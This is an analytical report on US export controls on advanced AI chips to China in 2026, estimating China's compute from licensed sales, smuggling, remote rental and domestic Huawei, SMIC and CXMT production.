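BIS adopted a narrower limit on total compute in November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). That equals about 750 H100s, by a calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or only about 210 B300s.

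This limit will age faster than a limit on single chips. If total compute sales keep growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, 12 million TPP will shrink by a factor of 39 in four years relative to new sales, while a fixed limit on single chips falls behind by a factor of seven. A cap set as a percentage of American compute avoids this problem. Developers may also evade the limit by splitting up a job. Tang and Tran report that catching a sensitive job spread over ten clusters might require a limit ten times lower, which would bring many harmless users under scrutiny. BIS tries to prevent splitting by counting linked data centres as one.

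### Revision and predictability

Frequent revision can repair a badly designed limit, as it did with the A800 and H800, but it also makes planning hard for Nvidia and its Chinese customers, because a chip can take years to design and a data centre runs for years. The A800 and H800 were legal to sell in China for less than a year, and the H20 went from legal to restricted to licensable within a few months of 2025. Chinese customers can reduce their risk by buying domestic chips, even slower ones. Tang and Tran similarly argue that each additional condition on sales may shorten the time in which American companies have any influence over China's AI industry.

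The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would put the limits into law. It would ban exports to China of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if their performance density was high enough. Nvidia could therefore still apply to sell H200s to China, but not a new chip designed to fall just below 21,000. The bill would also require a licence for any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, about a third of the H20's. BIS could not change these definitions until two years after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

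A freeze of two years or more would suit those who want the lead to grow. But if the limits had a gap like the one that let through the A800, closing it would take longer than it did in 2023. Nvidia and its customers would know the limits in advance but not which licences the government would approve, since the bill also requires officials to send each application to Congress 30 days before approving it.

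The bill is close to becoming law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, and it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. A former congressman argued in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the measures would add cost and uncertainty for American companies and push foreign customers towards other suppliers.

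A limit can also move predictably if the rule sets the timetable in advance. Under a published 18-month delay, for example, Nvidia and its customers would know on the day a chip came out when China could buy it. A limit based on China's best chip would be less predictable, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies could be sure of next year's limit. A later administration could still abandon either rule.

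## Stocks, licensed sales, smuggling and rented computing

A performance limit affects only new purchases. The chips a country already owns keep working, so an export rule doesn't immediately reduce its AI developers' compute. The effect comes later, as other countries keep adding chips.

### Why a cut in supply is felt late

Suppose a country stops adding chips while the world's total compute grows by a factor *G* each year. After *n* years:

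share of world compute = starting share / *G*^*n*

Josh You measured sales growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the world total will end up growing at the same rate, and a country that starts with 25% of it and adds nothing will have 10% after one year and 4% after two. If the total tripled each year, which is slightly too fast, the country would have about 8% and then 3%.

Chips also wear out, or become too slow to be worth the electricity. Nobody knows exactly how long that takes. Researchers still widely use the six-year-old A100, so the five years assumed in the last column below may be too short. Retirement matters little at first, because when a country's purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of its compute is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old.

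| Years after the cut-off | Share if the world total triples yearly | Share if it grows 2.5-fold yearly | Country's own compute still working, if chips last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 10% | 98% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 85% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |

A company that needs a fixed amount of compute, for example to recommend videos, would notice little for three years and then lose all of its compute over the next two. A company trying to match the best foreign models would struggle within a year or two, because its rivals would be training on several times as much compute while its own stayed the same.

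China's early purchases show how quickly an old stock of chips loses importance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 A100s before the first controls in October 2022, equivalent in compute to about 62,000 H100s. In late 2025, Nvidia was shipping that much compute every two days.

A short relaxation can undo much of what several years of restrictions achieved. If the country that had fallen to 4% could again buy a quarter of the world's new chips, its share would rise to about 17% in a year.

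### How much foreign compute China has

ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up every source of supply, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the models they train and run, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The supply estimate also ignores chips that have burned out.

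Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, made about 904,000 of the 2.8 million. The rest came through three channels:

| Channel | H100-equivalents, to about the end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Smuggling (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Renting abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

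The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, and China had access to about 14% of them. If the world total grows 2.5-fold in 2026, China has to add about 4.2 million to keep that share, which is more than it had accumulated in all previous years. A channel that delivers the same amount every year therefore contributes less each year relative to the world total, which is the comparison that matters in a race.

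The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a newer estimate in October 2026. It attributes about 24% of China's AI compute to remote access and 22% to smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. ChinaTalk's figures imply 36% for remote access and 16% for smuggling. The later date may explain some of the difference, but both estimates of remote access involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI says smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, but that figure isn't comparable with either estimate because it excludes rented chips.

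### Licensed sales

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue and made special models for the Chinese market. For the chips that followed the A100, ChinaTalk counts about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s sold in the year before BIS restricted them, and 1.5 million H20s sold up to April 2025. The H20s were the most numerous but equal only 224,000 H100s, though this conversion understates their value for running models, where their high memory bandwidth helps.

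Sales after the reopening in December 2025 could have exceeded all of this. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data reported in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. If they were all H200s, whose peak performance matches the H100's, they would have provided almost twice as much compute as China had ever bought legally, and about a fifth of what it needed in 2026 to keep its share.

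Very few of the chips arrived. In May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Shepardson and Freifeld report that none had received any H200s. At a congressional hearing on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that shipments had begun but were "very few", the South China Morning Post reported. Nobody has published a count of deliveries since. Nvidia had stopped these shipments by November, so a larger number could have arrived only in the few months after the hearing.

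The licensed sales channel was almost closed at the end of 2026, and Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in was at least as important as American policy. It could also reopen faster than the others, since Washington had been willing to approve large quantities. But the chips sold through it would be less useful each year as long as the licences covered nothing more advanced than the H200.

### Smuggled chips

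Smugglers don't report their sales, so estimates start from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total from both the selling and the buying side.

One calculation uses criminal charges and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply. The allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch's list of cases. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of technology, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, about 50,000 chips seemed to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Neither allegation has been proved. The Supermicro indictment specifically alleges that servers worth at least $510 million reached China,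 while Epoch accepts that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

Epoch then has to guess what share of smuggling has been detected. It assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess largely determines the estimated total. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total is about 190,000 at an 80% detection rate, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at 10%.

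The second method starts inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and sellers are easier to find. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, but each could have handled anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips, so the range is even wider than the first method's. The median from the first method is about 530,000 H100-equivalents and from the second about 700,000. Averaging simulations from the two gives 660,000 and a narrower range than either method. The narrower range is justified only if their errors are independent, but some of the same cases appear in both.

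ChinaTalk's lower total of 452,000 comes mostly from different assumptions about which chips people smuggled. The two estimates of the number of chips are fairly close, at 378,000 and 466,000, but Epoch thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each with the computing power of several H100s. New information can also shift both totals a lot. The Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

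Customs records provide a partial check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion could have causes other than smuggling. If it consists of smuggled servers at roughly Supermicro's prices, about 170,000 H100-equivalents passed through Malaysia alone, which fits total estimates of several hundred thousand better than the low end of the range.

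Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China. Nvidia has an interest in that view, since accepting that the problem is large would strengthen the case for tighter rules on its sales.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute roughly tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Nvidia's total shipments also almost tripled that year, so smuggling grew about as fast as the market. The restriction on the H20 gave Chinese buyers more reason to buy smuggled chips, and each newer chip provides more compute. Investigators have since broken up several large operations, which works against further growth. Smuggled chips may also wear out sooner than legal ones because Nvidia won't service them, and nobody outside China knows how well local engineers can.

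### Rented computing

A company that rents compute abroad doesn't own the chips it uses. Its supplier can keep buying the newest Nvidia models, so rented compute doesn't become outdated the way a purchased stock does. But the company loses access to all of it when the contract ends.

Until November 2026, American rules made renting advanced chips the easy option for Chinese customers. The worldwide rule of January 2025 never took effect, so companies in places such as Singapore could buy the chips without a licence and rent them to those customers. Cloud access, which Tang and Tran called "a path of least resistance", grew as other routes closed.

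Nobody has a reliable count of how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk added up the known data centres used by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, mostly in Southeast Asia, added allowances for American, European and other Asian providers, and multiplied the total to account for arrangements it hadn't found. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

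*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already add over 60% to China's own. ChinaTalk's median estimate would add 56% to the compute physically in China, and the Institute for Progress's 24% share about 32%.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training jobs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak, since a developer can run a whole training job inside one foreign data centre and send home only the finished model. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad could be a bigger obstacle.

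### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this channel with its remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The limit of 12 million TPP applies to the compute a foreign data centre provides to restricted companies, meaning those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

The abandoned worldwide rule would have been looser than the new limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, whereas the new limit covers the total compute a data centre provides to restricted companies, including what it installed earlier.

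Sellers must also find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the seller is presumed to know about the restricted use. Lawyers expect the obligation to be onerous. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to the information, particularly when the computing is rented through an intermediary.

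To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers applications case by case, taking into account how well each country enforces its own controls. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports monthly, according to The National Law Review. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination, with an exception for preapproved organisations. The Commerce Department can also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA reports.

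Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it remains unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

The main exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products on shopping sites or videos on social media. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that it applies only to systems used exclusively for recommendations, and excludes any that generate new content or include a model able to do so. This will be difficult to police because Alibaba and ByteDance run recommendation systems and also develop leading AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs.

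The rule may have a legal weakness. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers from Congress. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, a position that could expose data centres to penalties for past business. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and a company facing a large penalty would have good reason to test them in court.

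### Early effects and expected evasion

The rule applies to compute that Chinese companies already use, so it can reduce their supply much faster than a ban on sales can. If they lost all the compute that ChinaTalk estimates they rent, their total would drop from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, a ban on purchases alone would take almost four years to cut a country's working compute by the same share.

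Other customers would rent the chips that Chinese customers gave up. At the end of 2025 the rest of the world had about six times as much compute as China, counting the chips China rented as China's. If non-Chinese customers rented all of those chips instead, the ratio would become ten to one. That is an upper limit, since some Chinese customers will get licences, use the exemption or evade the rule.

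The first effects appeared within days. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre operator that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal the day after the rule took effect, according to Mint. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of the year and ByteDance as a major customer, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. Some operators had already written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed. These are anecdotes from the rule's first two weeks, and its main deadline is still ahead, but they suggest that operators expect BIS to refuse most licences.

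Chris Miller told the newspaper that the rule was a big shift as long as there was "at least half-hearted enforcement". Industry officials expect some smaller operators whose only customers are Chinese to smuggle their chips into China, where they would become part of its permanent stock. The rule would then have left Washington unable to cut off China's access to that compute. How often this happens depends on whether inspectors visit before the chips move. BIS had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, including one for all of Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand, and could have 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress pays for them.

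More inspectors would help, because one inspection can uncover a series of past shipments. A visit to a Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025 contributed to one of the largest smuggling prosecutions so far. But BIS is also short of licensing staff. According to Tom's Hardware, it lost almost a fifth of them, and the average decision took 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice as long as in 2023. The November rule adds applications for five countries. At the July hearing, Kessler called the enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for $215 million more, Legis1 reports.

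Fines alone may not deter smugglers. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, paid BIS $252 million for illegal exports to China, which was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. Restricted chips resell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times their original price. If a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, as Epoch assumes, fines of twice the goods' value would cost smugglers about half the value of everything they smuggle, which the mark-up covers. Prison sentences and blacklisting probably deter smugglers more. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed in November, more than two years after investigators began looking into the company, although Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

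Congress may attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require advanced chips to verify their location, so officials could find them without visiting. Nvidia has already built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but opposes making the feature compulsory.

None of this covers a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. BIS wrote the November rule for exports and for data centres abroad, and a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. Chinese customers who lose their suppliers in Malaysia could therefore rent from American data centres unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act or BIS finds another legal basis for stopping them.

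## How far China can replace foreign chips

If the United States manages to cut off rented and smuggled compute, Chinese companies will have to rely mostly on chips made in China. Huawei designs most of them. Each chip needs processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and for these Huawei depends mainly on SMIC. It also needs memory, and a packaging plant has to join the two. A shortage at any step limits the whole chain:

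finished chips = the smallest of the numbers that the processor, memory and packaging supplies each allow

compute produced = finished chips × performance per chip

If memory is the scarcest part, doubling SMIC's output adds nothing. Software then determines how much of the compute developers can use.

### Huawei's output in 2026

In a 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimated that the company would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch reached the total by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

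| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

By the same study's estimate, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, only 3.9 times as many as Huawei. But the average Nvidia chip has the compute of 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip about 0.6, a ratio of 6.6. Nvidia will therefore produce about 26 times as much compute, 23 million H100-equivalents against 0.88 million. Huawei's output is below 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

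Huawei's newest chip, the 950, counts as about half an H100, while Epoch's totals imply that its predecessor, the 910C, counts as about 0.8. The 910Cs make up 29% of the chips and almost 40% of the compute, and all of them use foreign memory.

Epoch estimates that Huawei makes 80% of China's AI compute, so all Chinese designers would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is roughly a quarter of the 4.2 million China needs to add that year to keep its share of the world total.

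### Processors from SMIC

SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces processors of the 7-nanometre class, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Without EUV machines, it prints the finest layers with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, exposing each one several times. Each extra exposure raises the cost and the chance of error. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

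Errors matter most for big dies, because a single defect can ruin one:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area of the die in mm²)

Epoch assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone processor work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and 18% of dies that size would work. The 950 uses two of about 400 square millimetres each, and 35% of dies that size would work. Huawei probably shrank its dies for this reason. The smaller dies would almost double the usable silicon from each wafer, the disc on which factories make chips, but make the chip weaker. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because many of them came from TSMC, which made about $500 million worth of wafers for a company secretly buying for Huawei.

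Analysts disagree about whether SMIC makes enough chips. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) puts its advanced capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month. It also suggests an upper bound of 3 million Chinese AI chips a year, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each. But SMIC could make 100,000 wafers in about six weeks at that capacity, so the true ceiling is much higher. Huawei's 1.5 million chips need about 3 million dies, which is also about six weeks of production. On these figures, SMIC is not the main limit, as SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted in September 2025.

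Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, take the opposite view. SMIC has to divide its advanced lines among the 15 chipmakers, and it also makes Huawei's phone processors. Which view is right depends on SMIC's yield, which outsiders can't check. With ten good dies per wafer instead of 30, Huawei's AI chips alone would take more than four months of SMIC's advanced capacity.

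### The memory stockpile and CXMT

Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last months of 2024, before American restrictions on HBM took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei then made roughly 300,000 older 910B chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910C chips with 128 gigabytes each. Making these chips used about 122 million gigabytes, including the memory lost in the fifth of packages that fail. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, or 430,000 with the HBM smuggled in 2025.

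The 80% figure is an assumption, but changing it moves the date only a little. If Huawei had received 90% of the stacks, it could make about 130,000 more chips, roughly one month's output at the 2026 rate.

CXMT cannot yet fill the gap. Reuters reported in October 2026 that CXMT was about to begin limited production of HBM3E, a newer generation than the HBM3 it already makes (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, The Standard). Only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. At those rates CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers for the same amount of memory. In tests its HBM3E also performed more like SK hynix's HBM3.

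Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concluded in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume and found no confirmed production at XMC. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks a little high.

The estimate could be much too low if Huawei's 950PR chip uses HBM. Epoch inferred from a photograph and the chip's modest bandwidth that it uses something close to LPDDR, an ordinary low-power memory. Tom's Hardware instead describes the memory as HBM that Huawei designed itself, made by a manufacturer Huawei hasn't named. If that is right, 750,000 of these chips would need about four times as much Chinese HBM as Huawei has in Epoch's model for 2026, and China would be producing far more HBM than analysts think.

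### Packaging and software

Packaging is probably China's strongest step in chip production. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and American controls still don't cover most of the equipment. However, TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) lists advanced packaging as severely constrained, alongside processors and HBM. Epoch treats memory as the limiting factor through 2028 and acknowledges that its figures are too high if packaging or processors run short first.

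Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, came out in 2018 and is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Software can greatly affect performance even on identical hardware. SemiAnalysis found that one Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text with one program for running models as with another.

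CANN should improve. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix its faults, and the 950 supports the style of programming that CUDA uses. Software for running a finished model is also easier to adapt than software for training one. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

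### Why memory matters less by 2028

To see what Huawei can sustain once the stockpile is gone, Epoch calculated its output with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out smuggled memory and the 950PR. The gap with Nvidia is then the product of two ratios, one for the amount of usable memory and one for the compute that each company attaches to a gigabyte of it:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
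|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow as CXMT raises its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, with better yields. Huawei would get 65% to 75% of that HBM, and other Chinese designers the rest. Huawei's share would let it produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

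The compute gap widens because Nvidia's chips are gaining performance per gigabyte of memory faster than Huawei's. Epoch expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to perform 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with 256 gigabytes, or about 148 trillion per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 960DT will have 288 gigabytes, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and should perform about 4,000 trillion operations, or 14 trillion per gigabyte. Nvidia's chip would therefore perform a little over ten times as many operations per gigabyte. Epoch's figure of nine compares the two companies' whole ranges.

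Doubling a chip's performance does not help Huawei much if the new chip also needs twice the memory. The 960DT and the full 144-gigabyte version of the 950DT both provide about 14 trillion operations per second per gigabyte of memory. From a fixed supply of HBM, Huawei can make one 960DT or two 950DTs, with the same total compute. It could put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more dies, and SMIC's production capacity might become the main limit.

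Nvidia's figure is also uncertain. Early reports said Rubin Ultra would have 1,000 gigabytes of memory, but Nvidia is reportedly considering much less because memory is so scarce. With 1,000 gigabytes, Nvidia would get only about a quarter as much compute from each gigabyte as Epoch estimates, and the total gap in 2028 would fall from about 100 times to perhaps 25. Even at the smallest gap in Epoch's range, Huawei would be more than 20 times behind.

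Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch also worked out an optimistic case for China in 2030. China would be able to make 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and would use 30% of that capacity for HBM. That would be 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch's estimate for Nvidia in 2026 is 23 million, so Huawei would still be at least four years behind in annual output.

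The same case shows how hard it is to gain on a leader that is growing quickly. Huawei's output would roughly double every year from 2026 to 2030, but Epoch expects Nvidia's output to grow slightly faster until 2028. If Nvidia kept up that pace for another two years, Huawei's output in 2030 would still be under 4% of Nvidia's, about the same share as in 2026.

### How Huawei compensates

Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the remaining gain, a factor of more than three, has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Larger dies fail more often, and a fault in joining them wastes all the good parts in the package. If the plan works, the 970 will come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Nvidia is also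 enlarging its packages, using processes that Huawei can't use.

Huawei is more competitive in very large linked systems. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new SuperPoD connects up to 8,192. A SuperPoD has about 17 times the total peak 4-bit performance of a rack of 72 B300s.

Nvidia's rack and Huawei's SuperPoD are hard to compare because any chip in the rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, 900 gigabytes per second. In a SuperPoD, data for a distant chip passes through several shared connections that can become congested. This is a smaller handicap for models that split their work among many "experts", or specialised parts, since Huawei says that 96% of the messages between them are only two bytes long. The large systems also need more power, optical cables and repairs. Huawei has not published measurements showing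 how well they perform. It had planned to link 15,488 chips in the system for the Ascend 960, but the one it announced in September links 4,096, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026).

Huawei can make so many 950PRs because they use cheaper memory. A model runs in two stages. The chip first processes the user's text, which is mostly arithmetic, and then writes the answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so a customer who used it for both stages would wait much longer for answers.

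Huawei's long-term plan is **stacked logic**, which it calls LogicFolding. It bonds one layer of transistors on top of another, which lets SMIC's process fit more of them into the same area and shortens the distance some signals travel. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that the first product to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, is already in the Mate 90 Pro Max. Huawei says folding raised density by 54%, cut power use by 41% and raised peak speed by 13%, but it measured the power and speed gains in different settings, so a phone doesn't get both at once.

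Moving from a phone chip to an AI chip will be difficult. If 70% of phone dies are good, about half of the two-layer stacks will work. At the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste. A large AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip. Epoch doesn't expect a folded Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation should stack logic two years earlier, on a much denser process.

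### Controls on chipmaking tools

SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines it stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts*. The controls came too late to prevent those chips, but Epoch expects SMIC to remain at 5 to 7 nanometres until at least 2030, mainly because it lacks EUV machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the ban on advanced DUV models applied only to particular Chinese companies, so others could still buy them.

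Chinese memory factories have lost more of their access to American tools. CXMT, a memory chip maker, has had none since January 2025, according to American Affairs, and has become a testing ground for Chinese tools.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type of DUV machine, to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other firms. It would also ban servicing the ones they already have. According to Tom's Hardware, China makes all its advanced chips on its installed ASML machines. A servicing ban would therefore work faster than most export controls, because existing production would fall as machines broke down. The bill had not passed by August 2026.

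### The case for faster progress

American Affairs makes the strongest argument that China will escape these limits. It expects that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to get half of its tools from Chinese suppliers, which would have been inconceivable in 2022. Huawei is also building its own factories in Shenzhen, though outsiders know little about them.

Chinese makers of chipmaking tools raised their share of their home market from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Before the controls, their share was between 10% and 15%. It is now 40% in etching and depositing thin films, two of the main steps in chipmaking. CSIS thinks most of these sales are for older kinds of chips. The gains reduce China's reliance on foreign tools, however much of the effort is a response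 to the controls.

Lithography is the exception, though China has made progress. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing the country's first immersion DUV machines. It planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Some critical parts come from Japan, according to TrendForce (2026). *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese design has lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

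Estimates of when Chinese-made DUV lithography machines will be good enough vary widely. TrendForce estimates that volume production of DUV machines is two to five years away. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) cites an estimate of 2038 for a machine that can make 7-nanometre chips.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. It completed a prototype in early 2025 that fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but the machine had not made a working chip when Reuters described it that December. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, which puts commercial use three to five years away. ASML's sources are in the 250-watt class. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine with the Chinese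 source would print at about 6% of the speed of ASML's. Huawei has confirmed that China is developing EUV machines but has given no date.

SMIC and CXMT have the money to expand. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its factories were 97.3% full, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of the year after a loss in the same period of 2025. CXMT runs three factories, each making about 100,000 wafers a month, and plans to raise the total above 600,000. But Epoch's optimistic case requires more than three times that much from all Chinese companies.

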